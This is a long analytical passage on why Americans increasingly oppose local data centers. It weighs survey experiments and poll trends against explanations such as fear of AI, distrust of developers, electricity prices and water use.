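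### Benefits that go elsewhere

Many of the institute's other findings point toward that simpler explanation. People's willingness to accept a facility depended heavily on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city. Data centers ranked lowest on expected local benefits, below even landfills. They were also the only type of facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home, and were highest for the country as a whole.

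Cole describes this as a key pattern behind NIMBYism, since people don't want to put up with local drawbacks for benefits that go elsewhere. That is hard to reconcile with the article's title. Respondents also expected data centers to benefit the country almost as much as nuclear plants would, which fits poorly with the idea that they were condemning the AI industry. Someone who thinks AI will ruin the country has little reason to give that answer. Averages can hide such people, though, and a respondent may think AI will make the country richer and still fear it.

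The written comments suggest that people judged both data centers and warehouses by their economic benefits to the town, whereas people who evaluated nuclear plants thought about safety. One in three people who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always positively. Only 15% of those who considered a data center mentioned jobs, and one in five of those comments was skeptical. In a group of about 200, that is about six skeptics, so the large difference in how many people mentioned jobs is more informative than the skepticism.

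The institute's best evidence for its conclusion is that people rated data center developers as the most opportunistic builders and warehouse builders as the least. Cole finds this surprising because Amazon was until recently the usual corporate villain. But the result fits general distrust at least as well as it fits dislike of AI. Distrust also can't explain the whole ranking, because people liked landfills less than data centers even though they thought landfill builders were less opportunistic.

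It is also unclear whether distrust causes the opposition. Cole suggests that people consider the developers opportunistic for not bringing local benefits. If so, a developer that employed more local people might seem more honest. But people who already distrust a developer may dismiss the benefits it promises. The institute could have tested whether distrust causes the opposition by randomly varying the owner of an otherwise identical data center.

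Stephen Ansolabehere concluded from the Salata Institute's survey that people do judge data centers on their merits, but the two surveys' findings are more similar than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, whether people would accept a building was closely related to what they expected it to do for their own area.

### Putting water and electricity in context

If Masley is right, better information should reduce the opposition. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Caltech researchers Clark and Halsey (2026) used random assignment to test a version of this idea, that people object to data centers' water use because they don't know how much water other industries use.

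In a December 2025 survey experiment, about 2,000 registered voters read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 to train an AI model, and that it had used about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity that month. A random third of the voters read only these figures. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools, or supply seven typical golf courses for a month. The rest read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes, or a new aluminum smelter, for a month.

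The comparisons made little difference. More than 60% opposed a local data center, and more than a quarter weren't sure. With roughly 700 people in each group, the survey could have missed an effect of a few points but probably not a ten-point effect. This is good evidence that a sentence of context doesn't win many people over.

The result is weaker evidence that people don't care about water or electricity, because the comparisons weren't clearly reassuring. Seven golf courses may sound modest, but 17 Olympic pools and enough electricity for 100,000 homes sound like a lot. If the figures comforted some voters and alarmed others, the effects could have canceled out. The researchers also never told anyone that a data center would use less water than they feared.

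The experiment also cannot show how much AI matters, because all three groups read that the data center was for training AI. Any dislike of AI would have affected them equally.

### How 37% minus 6% became "+31"

Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports much more success with persuasion. In May the center told 1,010 registered voters that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many reuse the same water for up to ten years. It then asked whether knowing this changed their view. Of these voters, 37% said they had become more supportive and 6% less supportive. The center subtracted the second figure from the first and reported that support "swings by a net +31 points".

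The reported answers are consistent with anything from a six-point fall in support to a 37-point rise, so support didn't necessarily rise by 31 points. Earlier in the survey, 29 of every 100 voters had a favorable view of data centers. If those 29 all became more enthusiastic and eight opponents softened from "very unfavorable" to "somewhat unfavorable", 37 people would have become more supportive, but the number with a favorable view would still be 29. If all 37 instead came from outside the favorable group and joined it, and nobody left, the number would rise to 66. If none of the 37 joined the group and the six who became less supportive all left it, the number would fall to 23.

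The center could have narrowed this range by asking voters for their overall view again after they read about the water. It could also have randomly chosen half the voters to skip the water statement and compared the two halves. Its report describes no such comparison group, and without one there is no way to tell how many people would have said they were more supportive after reading almost any favorable statement.

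There are signs that many respondents would say an argument had changed their view even if it hadn't. The center also tested eight arguments for data centers, and all of them scored between +24 and +37. Even the claim that AI can fight inflation did about as well as the others, according to a critique on Masley's blog. The critique offers social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems expected, as a possible explanation. Someone who has just read a reasonable-sounding fact may feel stubborn saying that it changed nothing.

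The center did ask one question both before and after a series of questions about AI and jobs, which included several arguments that AI wouldn't destroy jobs. The share of voters who said they were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its opportunities barely changed, from 57% to 59%. This question was about AI, not water, so the result doesn't prove that the water statement also failed to change opinions. But it does show how different results can look when a pollster measures opinions twice instead of asking people whether they changed their minds.

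The scores may still be useful for comparing the arguments, since all eight used the same format. One of the weakest, at +26, was that data centers "aren't just for AI" but also make it cheap to stream shows and store emails. The claim that AI will keep the economy growing scored +31. If AI were the main objection, separating data centers from AI should have worked better than praising AI. But the center also found that 60% supported building data centers to keep email storage free, and that support dropped when the purpose was AI. The two results suggest different answers, and neither comes from a randomized comparison.

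### Naming a price

In its June survey, the National Security Institute asked the 2,642 respondents who opposed a local data center or had no opinion how large a one-time tax rebate would have to be for them to say they supported the project. They were to imagine that a tech company had negotiated the rebate for every local resident. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only more than $1 million, and some said no amount would be enough.

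The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. Because $10,000 is the median payment, it would satisfy only about half of the people who didn't already support the project. Including the roughly 17% who already did, total support would reach nearly 60% if everyone behaved as they said they would.

The question involved no random assignment, and the answers don't show why people object. Dale might refuse any rebate because none would protect his daughter's job from AI, or he might take the $10,000 because blocking one data center wouldn't protect it either. Ruth might refuse a million dollars if she thought her family would run out of water. Some of the people with very high prices may oppose AI, but there is no evidence that most of them do.

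The median price also rose with income, from $10,000 for people in households earning less than $75,000 to $25,000 for those earning between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 for those earning more. The richest group may have named a higher price because their homes are worth more or because $10,000 means less to them, and probably not because they expect five times as much noise.

Researchers could offer each person a rebate of a randomly chosen size in exchange for accepting a data center, and record whether they agree. They could also randomly vary whether the data center trains AI models or processes bank payments. If people needed a much larger rebate to accept the AI data center, and both data centers had the same effects on the area, the difference would measure their objection to AI.

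Offering people randomly chosen rebates would also test Garimella's claim that people treat a bigger incentive as a red flag. If he is right, acceptance should level off or even fall as the rebate grows. The institute's question couldn't test this, because respondents chose the amount themselves and had no reason to suspect it.

The National Security Institute randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after, to see which kinds of community investment by companies they preferred. Measuring the same person twice makes small changes easier to detect. Comparing the conditions helps separate the effect of a particular investment from any general pressure to sound more agreeable the second time. Such an experiment is better at showing what makes an offer attractive than at explaining the original objection, because a town might welcome a new school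 from a company whether its residents were worried about water or about AI.

### Clean power and AI rules

The largest reported effect of better terms comes from changing the source of a data center's electricity. In a web survey of 5,428 people between January 30 and February 3, Blue Rose Research found net support of +25 with clean power and −16 with fossil power, a 41-point gap. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), which presents the results, doesn't say that the pollsters randomly assigned people to one question or the other. If the same people answered both, they could see that the questions were comparing energy sources, which may have widened the gap.

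Climate Power advocates for clean energy, so it has an interest in this result. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo that Climate Power commissioned, also found voters receptive to local data centers that run on clean energy. That suggests the energy source still mattered to voters after opposition rose in the spring.

The survey did randomize which pairs of data center issues people saw when it asked which of the two was more concerning. People chose higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it and energy consumption in 59%. An issue of average concern would be chosen half the time, so these are fairly strong results. They don't mean that 64% of people worry most about their bills, and they don't measure concern about anything the pollsters left out.

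*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The survey varied the rules for AI but kept the data center the same. When the data center came with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out of their community and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38% wanted to keep it out and 47% would accept it. The group calls this majority support, although 47% is a plurality.

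AI safety rules don't make a data center quieter or reduce its water use. If they made people less opposed by making them less afraid of AI, this would be some of the clearest evidence that fear of AI causes part of the opposition. But the group doesn't say whether it randomly assigned the two versions, and voters may have taken the appealing word "guardrails" as a sign that someone responsible was in charge of the whole project, including its water use. They may also have used the question to express support for AI regulation, since they preferred a data center with guardrails to one without rules by 74% to 6%.

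A better test would offer a third group the same data center with strict limits on noise. If those limits reduced opposition as much as AI guardrails did, people would probably be responding to regulation in general. If the guardrails reduced it much more, fear of AI would be more likely to explain the difference. Even then, the 38% who would still keep the data center out must have some other objection, or doubt that the guardrails would work.

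Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, compared two rebuttals to an economic argument for data centers. A call to protect consumers and make tech companies pay their fair share scored +44, while a call to slow or stop construction scored only +4. If most people wanted above all to slow AI, we would expect the second message to have done better. But the messages also differed in other ways, including the second's attack on "tech billionaires", so we can't attribute the 40-point gap to the call for a slowdown alone.

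### Two explanations for weak persuasion

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* cites Cremieux's claim that arguments raise support by only a few percent, and Caltech's results are consistent with an effect that small. Mowshowitz offers two explanations, that people don't believe the arguments or that their true objection is something else, and either can produce the same poll result.

Suppose a pollster tells opponents that a data center will reuse its water, and 5% of them change their minds. Water might be the deciding objection for only 5% of opponents, all of whom believed the pollster. It might also be the deciding objection for all of them, of whom only 5% believed the pollster, or for a quarter of them, of whom a fifth did. Roughly, the share who change their minds is the share for whom water is decisive multiplied by the share of those people who believe the reassurance.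 A poll that measures only how many people change their minds can't be used to work out either of the other two shares.

Garimella thinks the facts about electricity prices mostly favor the companies and infers that the anger must have another cause. But he also reports that residents refuse to believe what the companies tell them, so residents may still be angry about electricity prices.

Other evidence suggests that disbelief is common. Respondents in the Virginia experiment thought data center developers were the most likely of the four builders to break promises and alter facts. The Rainey Center asked voters about the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which tech companies promise to supply their own electricity so that residents' bills don't rise. About 56% supported it, but only 15% thought a voluntary pledge was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding. Many of these voters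 apparently like the promise but don't trust the companies to keep it.

Disbelief is a less convincing explanation for Caltech's results. Its figures didn't make the data center look good, so voters had little reason to distrust them. Voters may instead have found the comparisons irrelevant.

Asking people whether they believed the information only partly solves the problem, because people who already like data centers are probably readier to believe good news about them, so believers and doubters will differ in other ways. Randomly varying the source would work better. One group could hear about the water from the developer, another from the county's water engineer, and a third could learn that the permit requires the company to shut down if it exceeds a limit. If far more people believed the engineer than the developer, but no more of them changed their minds, water probably wasn't their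 main objection.

Even that wouldn't show that the main objection was AI, because people can have several objections that are each enough to make them oppose a data center. Suppose a man would accept a data center that solved the problems of noise, water use and higher electric bills, but would oppose one that left any of them unsolved. If a pollster convinces him that it will be silent, he still opposes it because of the water. If the pollster instead convinces him that it won't strain the water supply, he still opposes it because of the noise. Neither argument would change his answer, and someone who saw only those results might wrongly conclude that he had a hidden motive.

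### Changing several things at once

A conjoint experiment could help separate opposition to AI from opposition to a data center's other features. Researchers show each person pairs of imaginary projects with randomly chosen features and ask which one the person would rather have nearby. One project might train AI models, reuse its water, employ 40 people and belong to Microsoft, while the other might process bank payments, draw water from a river, employ 300 people and belong to a hospital. Because the features vary independently, the researchers can compare AI projects with other projects that have, on average, the same water use, jobs and owners. They can also check whether solving several problems together reduces opposition by more than the sum of the reductions from solving each one alone.

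*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, describes research on public opinion of data centers as limited. It concludes from earlier studies that people tend to accept data centers conditionally, depending on the costs, the benefits and the place. A conjoint experiment suits this finding because it can measure how much each of those conditions matters. If opposition is mainly about AI, a project's purpose should matter most. If it is mainly about local harms, the project's physical effects should matter most, and if it comes from general distrust, the project's owner should.

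Survey experiments depend on people reading the choices carefully, and they may not always do so. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people in March about bans on data centers and a proposed data center in their county. About 10% supported both a ban and the proposed data center. The researchers think these people didn't realize that a ban would stop the project.

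Some respondents who look confused may have known what they wanted. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium but said she would have signed it if it had exempted a data center at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that had struggled to find another use for the site. A voter could likewise oppose data centers in general but support one that would help her town, and she would look confused in a survey that gave her no way to explain the exception.

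## How opinion has moved, and who holds it

Americans turned against data centers within about a year, so one way to find the cause is to look at what else changed in that time. Heatmap's surveys of registered voters show the rise in opposition most clearly. In late summer 2025, 43% would have supported a data center near their homes and 42% would have opposed one. Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports that opposition reached 51% by about February 2026 and 71% by May, when support was 21%. Common Dreams reports that 75% were opposed in August, including 61% who were strongly opposed. Strong support fell from 13% to 4% over the year.

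Twenty points of the 33-point rise came between February and May 2026. An explanation has to account for both that jump and the slower rise before it.

Other pollsters who repeated their questions also found rising opposition, though from different starting points. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects several of these series. Change Research found that opposition to local construction rose from 26% in March 2025 to 65% in April 2026. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters comfortable with one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026.

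As late as February 2026, Bordelon and Miller (2026) reported in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers* that data centers weren't unpopular nationally, based on a January poll for POLITICO in which 28% opposed a data center within three miles of home. By October the figure was 50%, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). In mid-November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* found that 57% of likely voters opposed local construction, up from 52% in its July survey, and 35% favored it.

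Opinions of AI moved much less. Between early spring and early summer, as opposition to data centers rose 12 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys, the share of people expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39%, too small a change to be meaningful. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a longer Pew Research Center series on the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern about AI therefore jumped at least two years before opposition to data centers did. In 2023, most Virginia voters were still comfortable with a data center nearby.

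### A steady dislike and a sudden rise

These figures support Masley's argument that a steady concern about AI can't explain a sudden rise in opposition. Beliefs about data centers did change. Public First's polls show that more Americans came to see data centers as a drain on resources between January and July. In Morning Consult polls that Alberto cites, the share of voters who held AI data centers at least somewhat responsible for rising household electricity costs grew from 54% to 58% in one month in late 2025. People may also adopt such beliefs after turning against data centers, but the beliefs did become more negative at about the time opposition rose.

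The weakness in the argument is that a steady opinion can start to have effects once people have something to apply it to. Dale may have disliked AI since 2023 but had no view of data centers because he thought they stored people's photos. In the spring of 2026 he learns that the one proposed near him will train AI models, and he opposes it because of his opinion of AI, which hasn't changed in three years.

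An invented county of 100 adults shows how this would look in a poll. Fifty of them dislike AI in both years, while the number who oppose data centers rises from 40 to 70. The table gives two possible causes of the rise.

| | Opponents among the 50 who dislike AI | Opponents among the other 50 | All opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2026, if people learned that data centers are for AI | 45 | 25 | 70 |
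| 2026, if people heard that data centers drain wells | 35 | 35 | 70 |

In both cases, the totals would show a 30-point rise in opposition and no change in opinions of AI. To tell the two causes apart, a pollster would have to compare people who dislike AI with people who don't. If the news about AI caused the rise, 90% of those who dislike AI and 50% of the others would now be opposed. If the news about wells caused it, 70% of each group would be opposed.

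Even so, Dale's story can't be true of every opponent. Pew found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI. If all of them opposed a local data center, they would still account for only 52 points of Heatmap's 75%. The other 23 points, nearly a third of opponents, would be people who weren't more concerned than excited. Some of them may dislike particular uses of AI, since 37% of Pew's respondents were equally concerned and excited, but AI is less likely to be why they oppose a data center.

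### Did people learn what data centers are for?

In February, the polling firm Cygnal (2026) asked voters what they associated with data centers. The most common answer was enabling AI, but only 22% gave it, while 20% said storing data and 17% said surveilling Americans. This was just before the jump in Heatmap's surveys, so many people could still have made the connection with AI that spring.

But many voters were already opposed to data centers without connecting them to AI. Among voters who associated data centers with storing data, net support for one within 10 miles was −23, not much higher than the −29 among all voters.

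Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026) found that a quarter of adults in January had heard nothing about data centers. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The figures were 63% and 48% for the environment, and only 26% and 16% for local jobs. Hearing more may not have caused these differences, because people who follow the subject differ from others in income and education. If it did, part of what they heard was about power bills.

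Sam Chen, a Republican strategist in Pennsylvania, described a similar process to POLITICO. He said data centers sound fine to people because of the jobs, until they find out about the water and power. His account matches the bottom row of the table better than the middle one.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center came close to the comparison the table calls for, but it grouped people by how much they used AI instead of what they thought of it. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. If dislike of AI drove the opposition, heavy users should have been less opposed to data centers. They were only slightly less opposed, at 60% compared with 64% of those who hadn't used AI. How much people used AI at the start also didn't predict whether they would oppose a data center later.

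This is evidence against AI as the main cause, but it's weaker than it looks. In the middle row of the table, people who dislike AI are 40 points more likely to oppose data centers. If that were true of the whole country, two groups whose dislike of AI differed by 25 points would differ in their opposition by only 10 points (25% of 40). Annenberg found a difference of 4 points between groups of roughly 280 and 450 people, with a margin of error of at least 7 points. If the link were that strong, this result would be a little surprising but not impossible.

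The link between using AI and supporting data centers could also look weaker than it is, because young adults probably use AI more than older people and are more opposed to data centers. Fox's June poll found a much bigger difference, with weekly AI users far more likely than other voters to favor a local data center.

Public First did divide people by their opinion of AI, and it found a wide gap in opposition to data centers, which fits the middle row. But one year's results don't show that the gap widened as opposition rose, because people who dislike AI might have been more opposed all along. We lack a survey that asked the same people about both AI and data centers in 2025 and again in 2026.

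### The opinions of AI that did change

Public First's Seb Wride disagrees that opinions of AI stayed flat. He told ITIF that the rise in opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general". Pew's figure for all adults doesn't support him, but among those under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. McClain and Park also found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier.

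People have also become more worried about AI's effect on the environment, according to a September poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). But that worry is largely about data centers, so it may be another measure of the same change in opinion rather than a cause of it.

Fear about jobs rose only seven points in two years, which can't account for a 33-point shift in one year unless that fear also began to affect how people thought about data centers. Adults between 50 and 64 are a bigger problem for Wride's explanation. Their concern about AI fell from 56% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. If changes in concern about AI drove the trend, this group should have become friendlier to data centers, or at least no more hostile. But NationofChange reports that Robinson Meyer, Heatmap's executive editor, found a shift against data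 centers across age groups. Growing concern about AI may have contributed to opposition among the young, but it is a poor explanation for the shift among adults between 50 and 64.

### Party

By August, Heatmap measured net support at −43 among Republicans, −65 among independents and −75 among Democrats. Annenberg also found majorities opposed in all three groups: 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents. The divide isn't simply between left and right, though. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* cites a survey in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate ones.

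Democrats weren't always more opposed to data centers than Republicans. In the fall of 2025, Morning Consult found that 47% of Republicans and 41% of Democrats favored banning AI data centers near their communities. In Wisconsin, Marquette Law School asked voters in October 2025 whether the costs of large data centers outweighed the benefits, and Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically. Four months later their answers differed widely, according to the figures Alberto collected.

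| Wisconsin voters who said costs outweigh benefits (%) | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 53 | 55 |
| Independents | 55 | 76 |
| Democrats | 56 | 85 |

National polls for POLITICO show a milder version of this split. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 33% in January to 53% in July among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and from 26% to 33% among Trump voters.

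The difference in how far the two parties moved is hard to explain if people simply connected an old worry about AI to data centers. In 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI, at 50% and 51%, so if that concern were the only cause, the two parties should have moved by similar amounts. Something that differs between them must also have contributed. President Trump's enthusiasm for data centers may be one cause. Democrats' greater worry about the environment may be another, since half of them told Pew in January that data centers were mostly bad for it, compared with 31% of Republicans.

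But Republicans may have had the same reaction to AI and held back out of loyalty to Trump. Their support for data centers also fell sharply in Heatmap's surveys. In early 2026, their net support was −8 in cities and suburbs and −20 in rural areas. In August it was −43, more than 20 points below either figure. Pollsters agree that Democrats are more opposed, but disagree on how much Republican opposition has grown.

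### Age, sex and environmental worry

Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in March, but there was one by the summer, when Annenberg's survey found 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. In May, Heatmap had already found 80% of voters aged 18 to 34 opposed.

Beliefs about the environment fit this age pattern best, since 54% of adults under 30 and only 26% of those 65 and older thought data centers were mostly bad for it. Fear for jobs fits less well. In Pew's survey, 73% of the youngest group and 63% of the oldest expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A young opponent could easily have both reasons. General concern about AI doesn't explain the pattern, because it is slightly higher among people 65 and older (59%) than among those under 30 (55%).

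In Gallup's survey, women were somewhat more opposed to data centers than men, but the gap was wider for nuclear plants, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

Jones found a larger gap between people who worry about the environment and people who don't. If that worry caused the whole difference, removing it would lower opposition from 71% to 52%, the level among people who aren't worried and still a majority. Removing worry about energy supply and cost would, on the same assumption, lower opposition only to 65%. So most opponents who aren't worried about these problems must have some other reason, which could be noise, distrust or AI.

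### Living near a data center

Americans who live within five miles of a working or planned data center have about the same views as everyone else on how data centers affect the environment, energy costs and local jobs. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) found this by combining a map of data centers with Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults. It found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a working data center, and another 4% within five miles of a planned one. If opponents were mostly reacting to harm they had experienced, we would expect people who live nearby to think worse of data centers than other people do.

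Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, also says that people near proposed sites and those far from them are equally opposed, and concludes that the opposition isn't NIMBYism, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026).

Pew's finding suggests that most people didn't form their opinions by living next to a data center. It doesn't show that neighbors suffer no harm, because five miles is too far to hear a cooling fan, and a utility can spread the cost of new power lines over customers a hundred miles away. Living near an existing data center is also a poor guide to living beside a new AI campus, since some 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, where another large building may go unnoticed, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas.

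Axios describes Milltown Partners' figure of 8% as the share of opponents who know of a data center near their home, while Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle*, describes it as the share who live near one. If opponents are spread around the country like everyone else, nearly two in five live within five miles of a data center, so the two descriptions can't both be right. Many people apparently have a data center nearby and don't know it.

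Bove also reports that 8% of all Americans know for sure that there is a data center near their home, and 23% think there might be one. If both figures are correct, opponents are no more likely than other people to know of one nearby.

Miquel Vila of Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local disputes, told Bove that opponents who have no data center nearby think stopping data centers is the way to stop AI. "What they oppose is AI," he said. Some surely do oppose AI, but others may have read about harms elsewhere and want to avoid them at home.

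Most opponents don't want data centers near other people either. In its winter survey, Blue Rose Research found that 52% would not support building data centers near any residential area, while only 8% objected just to their own community. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country. We would expect these answers from people who want to slow AI, but also from people who think nobody should have to live near a data center.

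### Why Milltown found only 34% opposed

Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 registered voters from May 10 to May 20 and found 38% in favor of a data center near their home and 34% opposed. In the same month, Heatmap found 71% of registered voters opposed. The difference is too large to be chance, and the surveys were too close together for a change in opinion to explain it.

Some of it comes from people who took no side, since 28% of Milltown's respondents neither supported nor opposed a data center. The table's last column excludes such people.

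| Survey (2026) | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | Opponents as % of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, May | 49 | 40 | 45 |
| Milltown Partners, May | 38 | 34 | 47 |
| Heatmap, May | 21 | 71 | 77 |
| Annenberg, June–July | 14 | 61 | 81 |
| ITIF, August | 26 | 46 | 64 |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 35 | 57 | 62 |

Undecided people can't be the main explanation, because Annenberg had almost as many of them and still found 61% opposed.

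The choice of respondents doesn't seem to explain the difference either. Milltown interviewed extra voters in Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, but Heatmap found at least 69% opposed in every region of the country, so no mixture of states should produce 34%. Milltown recruited from online panels, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most people, but an online SurveyMonkey poll reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) found more than two-thirds opposed.

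The remaining possible explanation is the questions themselves. Milltown's result is closest to that of the May survey by Napolitan News Service, which described data centers in flattering terms. Milltown Partners' *Behind the backlash* says its survey was meant to identify the messages most likely to move public opinion. If voters read a friendly description or some of those messages before giving their view, that could explain much of the difference. Neither Axios nor Bove gives the wording or order of the questions, so this is only a guess.

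Among Milltown's respondents, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 16% opposed it, so at least 15% of the sample wanted a moratorium without opposing a data center near their own home, the reverse of NIMBYism. Axios suggests that such voters are wary of the pace and terms of construction but not of every data center. Others may not have considered whether their two answers were consistent, like the people in Caltech's March survey who supported both a ban and a local project.

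The low figure also limits what we can conclude from the 8%, which describes only the third of voters whom Milltown counted as opponents. Heatmap found twice as many opponents that month, and the additional ones may have been more or less likely to know of a data center nearby.

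## Whether the complaints about power, water, noise and taxes are true

Several arguments about opponents' motives depend on the partly true claim that data centers cause their neighbors few problems and pay their taxes. If the claim holds, people who complain about bills and wells are mistaken, and commentators may look for what is really bothering them. How much of it is true depends on the complaint, and often on where the person making it lives.

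### Electricity bills

A utility buys electricity from power plants at a wholesale price and sells it to households at a retail rate, which also covers transmission lines, local wires and taxes. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) cites Yale economist Kenneth Gillingham's estimate that the supply of electricity makes up only about 30% to 50% of a household's bill. Utilities often need permission from state regulators to pass on higher supply costs. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told McCullough that utilities generally spread the costs caused by data centers across all their customers, so a household can help pay for a power line it will never use.

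A new data center can lower electricity rates as well as raise them. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its wires and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so the wires cost customers 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing wires can carry the extra power, the cost falls to 8 cents for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new wires, the cost rises to 12 cents.

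Until recently, electricity rates seem to have fallen more often than they rose. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by utilities, found that the main per-unit costs of running a power system fell as demand grew. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* (2026), EPRI concluded that data centers made average US rates slightly lower between 2015 and 2024 than they would otherwise have been. Masley's *Data centers & electricity* concludes that data centers had not affected the average American household's bill as of 2025.

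McCullough cites a 2026 report by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for several causes of rising electricity prices other than data centers, including equipment costs, an aging grid and clean energy requirements. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), the consulting firm E3 points out that large rate increases have occurred where demand for electricity fell. E3 says the laboratory found similar results, except in the region served by PJM Interconnection. It also describes a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates after a county got its first data center.

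PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year, and it uses forecasts of demand to decide how much capacity to buy. If forecast demand grows faster than supply, the auction price rises for all the capacity PJM buys, including what it needs for homes. A forecast of new data centers can therefore raise a household's costs before anyone has built them.

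PJM's independent market monitor estimated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for the year beginning in June 2025, making it 174% more expensive than it would have been without them. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid’s Power Cost* (2026) gives a total of $23.1 billion for three consecutive auctions, or 49% of what the capacity cost. About $21.3 billion of that, more than nine-tenths, came from forecasts of demand beyond what existing data centers use, according to Utility Dive.

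A fourth auction in July 2026 added about $6.3 billion, as Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* (2026) reports. Utilities will pass these costs on to their customers, though the effect on each bill depends on the state and the utility.

Utility Dive (2026) reports that, according to PJM's market monitor, data centers accounted for $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of the year. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 of that monthly if its utility passed on the full amount. The cost may be higher, because the monitor's figure leaves out any effect on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission. But PJM's wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour in a year, so the $10.48 would account for less than a third of the increase even if all of it were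 new.

EPRI and the market monitor can both be right. EPRI's study ends in 2024, and the first of these expensive auctions covered the year starting in June 2025. Data centers may have lowered rates while the grid had spare capacity and raised them once that capacity ran out.

Data centers aren't the only reason PJM ran short. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) expect PJM's summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, largely because of data centers. They also find that constraints outside the market keep companies from adding supply fast enough. Nationally, Smith and colleagues calculate that data centers will account for 33% of the growth in electricity use between 2024 and 2030. Other new users would also have raised prices in a region that was slow to build power plants.

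### The 267% figure

The best-known number about data centers and power bills is usually misquoted. Bloomberg found that wholesale prices at some points on the grid near data centers had risen by as much as 267% between April 2020 and April 2025. McCullough found that Fortune, Senator Warren and CBS News had mistaken this for a rise in household bills.

Suppose a household pays $100 a month for electricity, of which $40 is for supply. If the cost of supply rose by 267%, the bill would rise by about 107%, to $207. Even that assumes the utility bought all its power at a node with the steepest increase. Masley adds that April 2020 is a misleading starting point because electricity was unusually cheap during the COVID lockdowns.

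Residential electricity prices rose 42% nationally over five years, and data centers were only one of the causes. Between March 2021 and March 2026, average residential prices rose 94% in Washington, D.C., and 74% in Maryland, where public agencies have named data centers as one reason for higher bills. But prices also rose 73% in Maine and 58% in New York, and PJM, the grid operator for Maryland and Washington, serves neither state. A Maryland resident who says data centers have raised her bill is right, though she may overestimate by how much, while a Maine resident has much less reason to blame them.

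### Water

A widely repeated claim is that a single chatbot prompt uses a whole bottle of water. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), Masley says the researcher behind this estimate now thinks current models use something like 30 times less. Masley estimates that making a pair of jeans takes about as much water as a million prompts.

Data centers' national water use is also modest. US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026). The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* puts their share of the public water supply at about 0.3%.

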